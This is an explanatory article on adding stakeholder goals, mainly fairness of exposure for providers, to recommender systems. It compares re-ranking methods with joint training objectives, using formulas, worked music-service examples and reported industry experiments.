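# Adding stakeholders to recommender systems: re-ranking after the model or training on a joint objective

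## Recommenders, stakeholders and the two ways to add a goal

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large collection and ranks them for one person, usually without that person typing a query. Social media feeds, news apps, music and video services and online shops all use them. Most of these systems predict what the user will do next, such as click, play, buy or share, and put the items with the best predictions at the top. The ranking also matters to people other than the user. A song that never comes near the top of anyone's list earns its singer very little, and a news feed can affect people who have never opened it. For about a decade, researchers in a field called multistakeholder recommendation have worked on building these other people's interests into the system.

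Engineers can add a new goal to a recommender system in two main ways. They can leave the trained model as it is and re-rank its recommendations, or they can include the goal in the objective the model is trained on. People disagree about which works better, partly because they mean different things by "better".

### From the catalogue to the list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and deliberately over-inclusive search, called retrieval or candidate generation, narrows possibly billions of items to a candidate set of a few hundred or a few thousand. A model then scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring ones make the list. Many systems add a re-ranking step, which compares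 the remaining items with one another instead of judging each alone, so that ten videos from one channel do not fill the page.

Newer model types have changed the components of recommender systems more than the order of the stages. The production system in *AgenticRecTune* (2026) has pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking stages, and the last of these handles properties of the whole list, such as topic diversity and business rules. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), which concerns recommenders that generate a user's likely next item, keeps retrieval separate from scoring. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code published by the social network X uses a single component called Phoenix for both retrieval and ranking, but Phoenix still retrieves by similarity search and then ranks by predicted response.

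The base model is the trained model that produces the scores, before any added layer acts on them. A simple one stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user and every item. To score a song for a listener, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Large platforms usually combine several predictions, such as the probability of a share and the expected watch time, with other signals, such as the credibility of the source.

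The embeddings come from past behaviour. A common training method, used for the base models in Li and Hong's *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026), takes an item that a user chose and one that the same user did not, and adjusts the numbers until the chosen item scores higher. It repeats this over the whole record of interactions. The resulting lists affect what users click and play, and those clicks and plays go into the data for the next round of training. *Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a feedback loop. Listeners rarely click on a song that the service never showed them, so the record contains little evidence of whether they would have liked it.

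### Whom the list affects

*Beyond Personalization* (2019) defines the score in a user-oriented recommender as a prediction of the user's preference, and the score in a multistakeholder recommender as a combination of the preferences of several parties, including the user. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the recommendations affect. Besides users, the closest stakeholders are the platform and the providers who supply the items, such as sellers, artists and publishers. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds the subjects of an item, such as a community in the news. The public can also be a stakeholder, sometimes through the law. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) gives the example of a music service under pressure to represent local music or female artists fairly.

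A model that learns from engagement can serve even its own users imperfectly. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that occurs in the ordinary use of a product and that people think correlates with value. The correlation is loose because, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a user may reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

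For providers, the problem is more mechanical. Training adds up errors over recorded interactions, so an artist with a million plays counts far more toward the total than one with a thousand. In *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe how the model under-represents users' taste for less popular items and popular items receive more exposure, which makes them more popular still. In a related test, Li and Hong attached a small trainable correction to a finished model and trained the correction for accuracy alone. Accuracy rose only marginally, and exposure was severely unequal.

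Some artists are popular because people like them, so unequal exposure alone does not prove that anyone has a grievance. Li and colleagues make a narrower complaint that is harder to demonstrate, which is that shopping sites may give very little exposure to products that are as good as the popular ones. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, cite an analysis of 330,000 users' listening records at one music service, in which music by female artists made up 25 per cent of what people played. That figure does not separate what the recommender suggested from what listeners would have chosen anyway.

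Evidence about harm to the public is even weaker. Stray and colleagues conclude that systematic studies generally show recommenders shifting the mix of content towards whatever engages users, but that the experimental designs were too weak to show whether this radicalises people.

### Where the new goal can go

Suppose a music service wants more exposure for lesser-known artists. It can intervene before, during or after training.

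Pre-processing changes the data before training. The service might copy each recorded play of a lesser-known artist, so that it counts twice, and then train the same model as before. Any model can train on the altered data, but Li and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy is unpredictable and that the unfairness may remain in the results. The operator must also be technically and legally able to alter the data.

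Joint training, which the research literature calls in-processing, changes the objective. In the common form that Zhao and colleagues give, the model minimises

L = L_rec + λ · L_fairness

where L_rec measures how badly the model predicts what users choose and L_fairness measures the problem the service wants to reduce, here the concentration of plays on famous artists. The engineers set λ, a number that fixes how much the new goal counts against the old one. One set of embeddings then has to serve both.

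Re-ranking, or post-processing, leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. The service takes the 200 highest-scoring songs for a listener and either adds a fixed bonus to the scores of songs by lesser-known artists or reserves two of the ten places on the page for them.

Pre-processing, like joint training, puts the goal into the model's parameters, so the service can change it only by training again. Most of the argument is therefore about whether to put the goal inside the model or add it afterward. A service can also use several methods at once.

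Re-ranking can use a trained model instead of a crude handwritten rule. Li and Hong freeze a trained recommender and train a small network, an adapter, whose output they add to each of the original scores. They train the adapter on an objective that includes both fairness and accuracy, but the method still counts as re-ranking because the base model never changes. Objections to fixed bonuses and quotas therefore do not necessarily apply to every re-ranking method.

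### Measuring exposure and accuracy

To compare these methods one needs a number for what providers get and a number for what users get.

Exposure is the attention that an item or provider receives. People look at the top of a list far more than the bottom, so researchers often give position k the weight 1/log₂(1+k). The first position then has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. A provider's exposure is the sum of these weights over all its items in all users' lists. Zhao and colleagues instead define exposure as the number of lists in which an item appears, so the term can refer to different measures in different studies.

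The position weights can turn small differences in score into large differences in attention. In a ten-item example from Pitoura and colleagues, one group's average score is 0.35 and the other's is 0.33, but when they discount each score by the item's position, the second group is 25 per cent behind.

The usual measure of accuracy is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which uses the same position weights. The item at position k contributes (2^r − 1)/log₂(1+k), where r is its relevance to the user, often 1 for an item the user chose and 0 for any other. NDCG is the sum over the list divided by the sum for the best possible order, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

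The Gini index measures how unequally exposure is spread. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, describe its two ends: at 0 all items receive the same exposure, and at 1 a single item receives everything. For n providers, with their shares of exposure p₁ to pₙ sorted from smallest to largest, one standard formula is

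G = Σ (2j − n − 1) · pⱼ / (n − 1), summed over j from 1 to n.

With two providers this is simply the larger share minus the smaller.

The measures can conflict even in a list of three songs. Songs A and B are by a famous artist, and the user would play both. Song C is by a newcomer, and nothing in the user's listening history suggests an interest in it.

| Order of songs | NDCG | Famous artist's share of exposure | Newcomer's share | Gini |
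|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 77% | 23% | 0.53 |
| A, C, B | 0.92 | 70% | 30% | 0.41 |
| C, A, B | 0.69 | 53% | 47% | 0.06 |

Each step towards equality lowers accuracy, and the second step lowers it much more than the first. None of the three lists beats another on both measures. They form a small accuracy-fairness frontier, which is the best accuracy attainable at each level of fairness. If the service replaces B with a song by the famous artist that the user would skip, and shows the newcomer third, the list scores 0.61 on NDCG and 0.53 on Gini, both worse than A, C, B. This list is off the frontier, so a service that showed it could help the newcomer without making the recommendations worse for the user.

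Real catalogues start out very unequal. Li and Hong's base model, trained for accuracy alone, had a Gini index of 0.73 across 196 brands in Amazon's beauty category and 0.94 across 1,645 brewers on the site RateBeer.

A comparison of two methods should measure how close each comes to the frontier, because moving along it only improves one score by lowering the other. Adding the two scores together does not measure that distance. In a three-system example from Rampisela and colleagues, the system that is best on fairness has the highest plain average, but a different one lies much closer to the balanced point on the frontier.

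Two cautions apply to all such figures. First, aiming for a Gini index of 0, which means equal exposure, is a policy choice. Li and Hong use it as their default target but note that a platform could instead aim for exposure in proportion to the size of each provider's catalogue. Second, when researchers calculate NDCG from recorded interactions, a song the user never heard counts as irrelevant, even if the user would have loved it. The measured drop in NDCG from promoting unknown artists may therefore overstate what users lose.

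### Three questions that debates often merge

The choice between joint training and re-ranking can depend on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the system is first installed, on whether the effect lasts, or on what an organisation can build, inspect and maintain. Evidence about one of these factors is not enough to resolve the others.

Surveys tend to favour joint training for the installation-day trade-off. Pitoura and colleagues write that it typically reaches a better balance because the objective contains both goals. Zhao and colleagues write that a strongly biased base model limits what re-ranking can repair. These are general expectations, not measurements. Pitoura and colleagues also note that joint training cannot guarantee fairness in the lists users finally see, because fairness enters only during training. A re-ranking rule that reserves two places in ten does control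 the final list, provided that the candidate set contains suitable songs.

Whether the effect lasts depends on the feedback loop, which a test on one day's data cannot capture. The music service might install a re-ranking layer in January and retrain its base model in June on the plays that followed. If listeners liked the newcomers, the retrained model scores them higher and the layer is needed less. If listeners skipped them, the retrained model may score them lower than before, and the same bonus lifts fewer of them onto the page. Erosion is such a loss of effect, which occurs when the base model's scores or data counteract the added layer. Joint training goes through the same loop, but each retraining applies the fairness term again with the same weight unless someone removes it or reduces λ.

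That proviso is an organisational matter. Stray and colleagues, several of whom work on large recommenders, report that after a change of this kind product teams often set numerical guardrails, which limit how much any later change may lower the new metric, because another team's update can unintentionally undo the improvement. Teams also keep monitoring the output, and they negotiate internally when a gain in diversity comes with a drop in engagement. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that little of this is publicly documented.

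An engineer can see what re-ranking changed by comparing the lists before and after it. Re-ranking also lets a company change its goal without retraining the base model, whereas Li and Hong consider costly retraining unavoidable with joint methods whenever the fairness requirement changes. Changing a joint objective adds much less expense for a company that already retrains its model every night than for one that retrains twice a year.

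## How re-ranking after the model works

All re-ranking methods take a score for each candidate item and a label for its provider or group, and produce a new order. Some choose the item for one slot at a time, some order a whole list at once, and some order the lists of every user on the service together.

Suppose a music service has three slots to fill for a listener and five candidate songs. Artist A's songs have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and artist B's have 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking the songs by score gives A all three slots. With position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the list has a total value of 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 1.75.

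If the service requires one song by B, putting B's better song in slot 3 in place of A's weakest reduces the list's position-weighted score the least. The score falls by 5.7%, and B gets 23.5% of the exposure. If B's song takes slot 2 instead, the score falls by 7.9% and B gets 29.6%. Both reductions in score are accurate only if the base model's scores are accurate.

### Filling the list one slot at a time

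The simplest methods are greedy: they fill the first slot, then the second, and so on. An early one is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and summaries. For each slot it picks the remaining item with the highest value of

λ · score − (1 − λ) · similarity to the closest item already in the list

Suppose two songs have a similarity of 1 if they share an artist and 0 otherwise. In the example, λ = 0.9 leaves all three slots with A, λ = 0.8 puts B in slot 3, and λ = 0.7 puts B in slot 2. An engineer cannot predict B's exposure from λ alone, because it also depends on the scores in each list.

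Harald Steck of Netflix proposed calibrated recommendations in 2018, which give the whole list a target. A listener who plays mostly jazz and some folk may get no folk at all, because the tenth jazz song still outscores the first folk song. Steck's method looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) · total score − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the share of each genre in the user's history and q is its share in the list. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is 0 when they match. The algorithm builds the list by repeatedly adding the item that raises this value most. Steck meant it to serve the user's own range of tastes, but an operator could set p to any target, including a share for each artist.

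In both formulas a large enough gap in scores can outweigh the added goal. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, set a minimum instead. The operator names a protected group, a minimum share p and a significance level α. The algorithm then tests the top of the list at every length: the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on. The comparison is with a process that fills each place by tossing a weighted coin, which comes up "protected" with probability p. If the first k places contain m protected candidates, the list passes at that length when

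F(m; k, p) > α

where F is the binomial cumulative distribution function, the probability that the coin would give m or fewer. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the coin leaves the first four places without a protected candidate 13% of the time, and the first five 7.8% of the time. A list may therefore open with four unprotected candidates but not with five. By the ninth place it needs two protected candidates.

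FA\*IR computes these minimums in advance and keeps the protected and unprotected candidates in two queues, each in score order. It takes the higher-scoring of the two front candidates, unless that would miss a minimum, in which case it takes the protected one. In one of Zehlike and colleagues' examples from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, the list for "economist" had a woman first and then nine men, so it fails at p = 0.4.

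The statistical test is lenient on short lists. With three slots, even p = 0.5 doesn't require any protected candidates, because a fair coin would select none one time in eight. Testing at every length also raises the chance of rejecting a fair list by accident, so FA\*IR has to adjust α. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) corrects that adjustment, which had failed for very short lists with a low p. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) raises the more basic objection that such minimums don't account for merit. The same minimum applies whether the next protected candidate is just behind the others or far behind them.

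*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn re-ranks candidates in the search tool it sells to recruiters. If a group's target share of the list is p, its members must fill at least p · k of the first k places, rounded down, and at most p · k, rounded up. For each place, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are about to fall below their minimum. If there are none, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

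In the five-song example, a 40% target for B puts B's song in slot 3, and a 50% target puts it in slot 2. FA\*IR, also set to 50%, would not have changed the list.

For each search, LinkedIn sets the target to the gender distribution among all members who meet the recruiter's criteria. One model shortens the pool of candidates, a second orders those who remain, and the re-ranker runs after each. For three weeks in 2018, the company showed re-ranked results to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters. Results were representative in 95% of searches with the re-ranker and 33% without it. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number that candidates answered positively changed by a statistically significant amount. The test did not measure who was hired. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranker to all recruiters.

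This greedy rule can fail with four or more groups, because two groups may reach their floors at the same place in the list and only one can have it. Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with three groups or fewer, so the rule was safe for gender but would not be for, say, nine combinations of gender and age. For such cases they offer a variant that waits until a floor is due, inserts a candidate from that group, and then moves the candidate up the list as far as score and the other floors allow. It always meets the floors, but in simulations the simple greedy rule had the highest NDCG of their fair methods. All of these rules assume enough candidates from each group, so the operator needs a fallback for searches that return too few.

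### Choosing probabilities instead of a single list

In the example, a single list with one of B's songs can give B 23.5% or 29.6% of the exposure, but nothing in between. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, avoid this limit by choosing the probability of each item appearing at each position, so the service can show different lists on different occasions.

In the paper's running example, three male job applicants have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three female applicants have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. When the applicants are ranked by relevance, the women get 45% less exposure than the men under the paper's position weights, though the paper reports 30%.

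Let u_i be the expected value of item i to the user, v_j the weight of position j, and P_ij the probability that item i appears at position j. The method solves this linear programme, an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns times fixed numbers:

maximise Σ_i Σ_j u_i · P_ij · v_j

subject to

- Σ_i P_ij = 1 for every position j, so that each position holds one item;
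- Σ_j P_ij = 1 for every item i, so that each item has one position;
- 0 ≤ P_ij ≤ 1 for every i and j;
- Σ_i Σ_j f_i · P_ij · v_j = 0, the fairness constraint.

When the list is shorter than the candidate set, as in the five-song example, some items do not appear, so the second constraint becomes "at most 1". *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) develops this version.

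The numbers f_i determine what counts as fair between two groups, G₀ and G₁. For equal average exposure, f_i is 1/|G₀| for each item in G₀ and −1/|G₁| for each item in G₁, where |G| is the number of items in G. For exposure in proportion to merit, the engineer also divides each f_i by the group's average value to users. For clicks in proportion to merit, the engineer then multiplies the result by u_i, assuming that users click only on items they both look at and find relevant. Singh and Joachims call these three versions demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact, after concepts in discrimination law and algorithmic fairness.

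The solution is a table of probabilities, which the service must convert into a ranking it can show users. A standard method, the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition, turns the table into a weighted mix of at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings for N items. The service then draws one ranking at random, using the weights as probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity so that the same person sees the same order when repeating a search.

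The table below shows how different requirements change the five songs. Each list gives the artists in order. Where a list mixes artists, it is the mix that loses the least predicted relevance, though in the last row several mixes tie and only one is shown.

| Requirement | Lists shown | B's exposure | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A A A | 0% | 0% |
| One song by B in slot 3 | A A B | 23.5% | 5.7% |
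| 25% of exposure for B | A A B (75%), A B A (25%) | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Exposure in proportion to average score | A A B (38%), A B A (62%) | 27.3% | 7.1% |
| One song by B in slot 2 | A B A | 29.6% | 7.9% |
| Equal exposure per song | A B A (40%), B A A (60%) | 40.0% | 13.0% |

How much value the ranking loses depends heavily on the definition of fairness. Equal exposure per song lowers the value nearly twice as much as exposure in proportion to score, because it ignores how much the listener is likely to enjoy each song. Singh and Joachims find the same with their job applicants. When the applicants' relevances are close together, equal average exposure lowers the ranking's value by only 0.4%. If the women's relevances are instead 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the constraint produces the same ranking, but the value falls by more than a fifth.

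Merit-based constraints avoid that problem, but they measure merit with the base model's estimates. If the model underrates a group, the constraint entitles the group to less exposure. Singh and Joachims assume that the true values are known and leave the estimation to other methods.

Some constraints can't be met. If the service showed all five songs instead of three, B would get 27.7% of the exposure even in the last two places. Its share in proportion to average score is only 27.3%, so no mix of lists would give B exactly that share. The operator could instead require *at least* the proportional share, which the ordinary ranking would meet.

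The method also takes a lot of computation. With 200 candidates, a full ranking has 40,000 unknown probabilities, and the service has to solve for them while the user waits. Geyik and colleagues considered the method impractical at LinkedIn for this reason.

### Sharing exposure across many users

All the methods so far treat one list or one query at a time, but artists earn their living from their total exposure across lists. Suppose a second listener loves B, whose songs score 0.95 and 0.85 for this person, while A's scores are the same as before. The base model gives B the first and third slots on the second listener's page, so B has 35% of the exposure over the two lists. A rule that gives B at least 25% of total exposure therefore changes neither list, whereas a rule that requires one song by B in every list still makes the first listener's list 5.7% worse.

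Applying the requirement to the total over many lists sacrifices less relevance, because the service can send each song to the people who want it. It also allows some lists to contain no B. This hardly affects an artist's income, but it matters more at LinkedIn. A recruiter with one vacancy sees one list, and a balanced total over other recruiters' searches does not help the women this recruiter never sees. Geyik and colleagues deliberately applied their requirement to each list.

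*FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known method for spreading exposure over many users. It measures a provider's exposure as the number of users whose lists include it. In one test, on 11,172 users and 855 businesses from Google's local listings, an ordinary model recommended 20 businesses to each user, and the least exposed half of the businesses received 5% of the total exposure. Always recommending the least exposed businesses made exposure nearly equal, but users got much worse lists, and some users lost far more than others.

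Patro and colleagues propose that every business appear in a minimum number of recommendation lists, which they compare to a minimum wage. If m users each get k recommendations and there are n businesses, the highest minimum that every business can have is k · m / n, rounded down. In the Google data, that is 261 lists. The operator can choose a lower minimum.

FairRec then lets the users take turns, each time giving a user the most relevant provider that still has guaranteed places left and is not yet on that user's list. When the guaranteed places run out, the users' own top choices fill the remaining slots. This method guarantees that all but at most k providers reach the highest possible minimum. It also guarantees that no user would prefer another user's list to their own once the best item was removed from the other list, which economists call envy-freeness up to one item. *Towards Fair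 Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) adds a swapping step that improves the users' results and keeps the same guarantees.

FairRec's weak point is that it counts every slot as equally visible, so a business could receive its whole guaranteed minimum of exposure in twentieth place. FairRec can also be slow. In Li and Hong's tests, it did not finish within the time limit on RateBeer, which has about 49,000 beers.

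*CPFair* (2022) treats re-ranking as a mixed-integer programme, in which many of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The base model supplies a list of N items for each user, and the programme selects K of them by marking each item 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). Its objective weighs the relevance of the kept items against two gaps, one between groups of users and one between groups of producers. The user gap measures whether one group of users gets worse recommendations than another, a harm that a provider-only rule can miss. A follow-up, *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (2024), reports better combined fairness for users and producers in essentially all of 128 test cases across eight datasets.

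Group targets can hide inequality inside the groups. Li and Hong found that CPFair moved exposure from the most popular providers to the middle and bottom groups, where a few providers received most of it. They were comparing CPFair with their own competing method, but the weakness follows from the design, since a group's total exposure doesn't measure how evenly its members share it.

FairRec needs all the users at once, but a real service has to answer each user before it knows who comes next. *P-MMF* (2023) is designed for this case. It treats exposure as a resource to allocate, and adds a term for the worst-off provider (the "max-min" in its name) to the users' total preference. It works in the dual space, which in practice means tracking an adjustment for each provider and updating it as users arrive, instead of solving for every user and item together. P-MMF has a proven bound on regret,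 the shortfall against the best allocation possible with full knowledge of the arrivals. A later version, LTP-MMF, extends the idea to repeated rounds of retraining.

The linear programme of Singh and Joachims can also cover many users, but this takes much more computation. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024) gives each user a separate table of probabilities and adds up each item's impact over all users. Instead of using a fairness constraint, it maximises the product of the items' impacts. The product is close to zero if any one item's impact is, so this objective strongly discourages leaving an item with almost no impact. A service with a million users, 200 candidates for each and ten slots would need to compute two billion probabilities, so the paper focuses on solving the problem faster.

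### Correcting the scores

Another family of methods changes the scores and then sorts by them as usual. The correction can be computed in advance, so it adds little delay when a user opens the app.

LinkedIn used a re-ranker in its suggestions of people to connect with. Members who rarely visit the site appear less often in the training data, so the model may underrate them. In *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) aim for equality of opportunity, which means that among people who would get a positive response (here, an invitation), scores should have the same distribution for frequent and infrequent visitors.

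The correction replaces each score with a rank within the person's own group. A score s in group c becomes F_c(s), where F_c is the cumulative distribution function of the scores of people in that group who got a positive response. For example, suppose a score of 0.4 is higher than the scores of 80% of the infrequent members who received invitations, and a score of 0.7 is higher than the scores of 80% of the frequent members who did. An infrequent member who scores 0.4 and a frequent member who scores 0.7 then both get a corrected score of 0.8. A further step maps the corrected scores back to the original scale, in case other systems use them.

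Whether someone gets an invitation depends on their position in the ranking as well as on who they are. Nandy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to invitations to people in lower positions. If w_j is the probability that someone who would get an invitation in position 1 would also get one in position j, each invitation to someone in position j is weighted by 1/w_j. This assumes that position has the same effect for all searches and people, and that anyone who would be ignored at the top would also be ignored further down.

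The operator can also apply the correction partly:

final score = α · corrected score + (1 − α) · original score

where α is between 0 and 1. LinkedIn tested the method on live traffic with α = 0.99, learned the correction from two weeks of data, and applied it to the top 100 suggestions. Invitations to infrequent members rose by 5.72%, and accepted invitations by 4.85%. Frequent members saw no statistically significant change. Nandy and colleagues conclude that the re-ranking improved the recommendations overall. An alternative version, which also equalises the scores of people who get no invitation by moving some scores at random, raised the same two numbers by 2.77% and 2.26%.

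The guarantee applies to the two groups over all searches combined, so any single list may still favour one group. It also measures merit by past behaviour. If users avoid inviting members of a group out of prejudice, fewer of that group count as deserving an invitation, and the re-ranking does not correct for this.

Nandy and colleagues use one curve per group. Li and Hong's method, post-hoc fairness adaptation (PFA), learns a separate correction for every pair of user and item. The final score is

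final score = base score + learned correction

or, for user u and item i, ỹ_ui = ŷ_ui + Δ_ui. The frozen base model supplies the first term and the adapter the second. The adapter reads the user's embedding and the item's embedding, 32 numbers each, and returns a single number to add. The default adapter has 2,113 parameters.

The aim in training is for each provider's share of exposure to match a target share. Li and Hong first divide the providers into the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20% by past exposure. The fairness loss is then

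L_fair = λ_inter · KL(group shares ‖ target group shares) + λ_intra · Σ_c (share of group c) · KL(shares within c ‖ target shares within c)

The first term spreads exposure across the three groups and the second spreads it within each group, which addresses the weakness Li and Hong found in CPFair. The total loss adds an accuracy term, λ_acc · (1 − NDCG), to keep the adapter from improving fairness by making useless recommendations.

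There is a technical obstacle. Neural networks learn by following small changes in the loss, but a small change in a score usually leaves the order of a list unchanged, and then suddenly swaps two items. Li and Hong therefore train with a soft version of sorting. It compares neighbouring items and swaps them by a fraction

½ + (1/π) · arctan(β · (lower item's score − upper item's score))

With the paper's setting of β = 10, two correctly ordered songs with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 are still treated as about 15% swapped during training. These partial swaps let exposure and NDCG change smoothly with the scores. After training, the service sorts in the ordinary way.

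PFA had the highest NDCG and the lowest Gini index of the nine fairness methods in Li and Hong's main comparison. But its behaviour depends heavily on its settings. When λ_acc, the weight on the accuracy term, was 0.01 or more, that term dominated and the adapter learned to change almost nothing.

The exposure targets also need to be chosen carefully. Li and Hong's default, which they chose as a representative policy for their comparison, gives each of the three provider groups a third of the exposure. Because the middle group has three times as many providers as either of the others, each provider in it is due only a third as much exposure as one in the top or bottom group.

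A new target requires retraining only the adapter. The adapter also has to be retrained whenever the base model is, because the retrained model produces new embeddings and the adapter learned its corrections from the old ones.

### Floors, penalties and multipliers

Most of these methods either require the new goal to be met or trade it against the score. LinkedIn's floors, FA\*IR and FairRec's minimum exposure are requirements. The constraint in the linear programme is also a requirement, but it holds only on average. Maximal marginal relevance, calibration, CPFair, P-MMF and PFA put a weight on the goal. The simplest ways to do this are to add a fixed bonus to some items' scores or to multiply those scores by a factor. Facebook, for example, has demoted posts by multiplying their scores by factors below 1.

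With a hard floor, the operator knows what the provider will get but not how much worse listeners' recommendations will be. Reserving slot 3 for B makes the first listener's list 5.7% worse. If B's better song had a score of 0.69, the list would be 0.3% worse, and at 0.05 it would be 18.5% worse. The floor applies in all three cases, even at 0.05, when the listener almost certainly does not want the song.

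With a bonus, the operator instead decides how much score to give up for a song by B, and the exposure varies from list to list. In the example, a bonus of up to 0.2 changes nothing. A bonus between 0.2 and 0.3 puts B in slot 3, and one between 0.3 and 0.4 puts B in slot 2. Just above 0.4, B's better song moves to the top and B's other song takes slot 3. B's exposure then rises from 29.6% to 70.4%, and the loss from 7.9% to 27.7%. An operator who raises the bonus gradually may therefore see no effect at first and then far too large an effect. These jumps partly average out over many users with different scores.

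A multiplier also changes the ranking only when it lifts a score past a threshold. Multiplying B's scores by 1.5 turns 0.5 into 0.75, which is enough for slot 3. A multiplier adds more to B's high-scoring songs than to its low-scoring ones, which is an advantage over a fixed bonus if the scores are reliable. But the embedding models that Li and Hong use can produce scores below zero, and multiplying a negative score by 1.5 lowers it.

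The difference between floors and weights matters when the base model changes. Suppose the service retrains its model and the score of B's better song falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while A's scores stay the same. The multiplier of 1.5 now gives 0.675, just short of A's 0.7, so B drops off the list even though the re-ranking rule is unchanged. With a floor, B keeps slot 3, and the listener's loss rises from 5.7% to 7.1%.

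## How a joint training objective works

Joint training minimises a sum of two losses, one for predicting users' choices badly and one for missing the added goal:

total loss = user loss + λ · stakeholder loss

Each training step uses a batch of recorded interactions to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each parameter. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the total loss is the gradient of the user loss plus λ times the gradient of the stakeholder loss, so λ sets how much weight the stakeholder loss has in each update.

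Suppose a newcomer's song has a target score of 0.5 based on past plays and 0.8 based on the new goal, and each loss is the squared distance from its target. If λ is the weight on the new goal's loss, the total loss is lowest at a score of (0.5 + 0.8λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.65 for λ = 1 and 0.725 for λ = 3. The score gets closer to 0.8 as λ grows but never reaches it.

The service could get the same 0.65 by adding 0.15 to the score after training, and under some conditions the two methods give the same results across a whole system. But training can rarely change one score alone. To raise this song's score, it has to change the song's embedding or the listener's, and either change affects other scores.

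The size of λ means little by itself, because λ converts between two quantities with different units. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo, 2018) presents a method called DELTR, which penalises the squared gap in average exposure between a protected group and everyone else. In two of the paper's experiments, the weight on this penalty ranged from 3,000 to 200,000. DELTR measures exposure by the chance of being ranked first, which averages 0.005 per person in one of those experiments, where each list had 200 people. A gap of 0.005 squares to 0.000025, and multiplying by 200,000 gives a penalty of 5. That is close to the ordinary loss of 5.3 for a model that gives all 200 people the same score.

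An operator would usually prefer to set a limit on unfairness and let the training find λ. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, start by framing the problem this way, maximising the ranking's value to users while keeping disparity below a limit δ. They then choose λ instead, because it is easier, train the model, and measure the resulting δ.

### Comparing pairs of items at Google

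Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, tested a joint objective on a large production recommender at Google. Its ranking model was a neural network that predicted clicks and what users did after clicking. They were concerned about a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of all items. The paper does not identify the subgroup.

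The team needed evidence of users' preferences that did not depend on the existing model's ranking. For a small share of requests, the system picked two candidates at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. If the user clicked one, the team recorded which. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these clicked pairs in which the model scores the clicked item higher.

A single accuracy figure for each group can hide that one group's items are ranked below the other's. Suppose groups A and B have three items each. In one case, the list is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In another, the list is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both clicked items rank above two of the other five, but the second list places every item from B below every item from A, even though the user wanted one from B. Beutel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on pairs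 across the two groups separately from accuracy on pairs within a group.

Their objective is

ordinary loss + |correlation between margin and group|

where the margin is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score, and the group is that of the clicked item. If the model separates clicked from unclicked items by a wider margin in one group than in the other, the correlation is not zero and the loss rises. The formula has no adjustable λ, so the weight is in effect 1. The team applied the penalty to pairs across groups and kept half of the random pairs for evaluation.

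The table gives the relative advantage in pairwise accuracy of all other items over the subgroup.

| Pairs compared | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Across the two groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within each group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The penalty nearly closed the gap it targeted but did not narrow the gap within groups. It did this partly by making the model less accurate on clicked items from outside the subgroup. Beutel and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because the original model had ranked those items more accurately against subgroup items than against other items from outside the subgroup, which suggests that it was exploiting the difference between the groups.

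Overall engagement did not change in most live experiments. That is a good result for this change, but it is weak evidence of how much engagement would be lost if the method were applied to a larger group, since even a serious loss on 0.2% of items would hardly affect the total.

The new model also ranked subgroup items above others more often than expected from their click rates. This reflects a conflict between pairwise fairness and calibration (the match between predicted and actual click rates). If users click 10% of the items in one group and 8% in the other, a model that predicts its group's rate for every item is perfectly calibrated, yet it ranks the whole first group above the whole second group.

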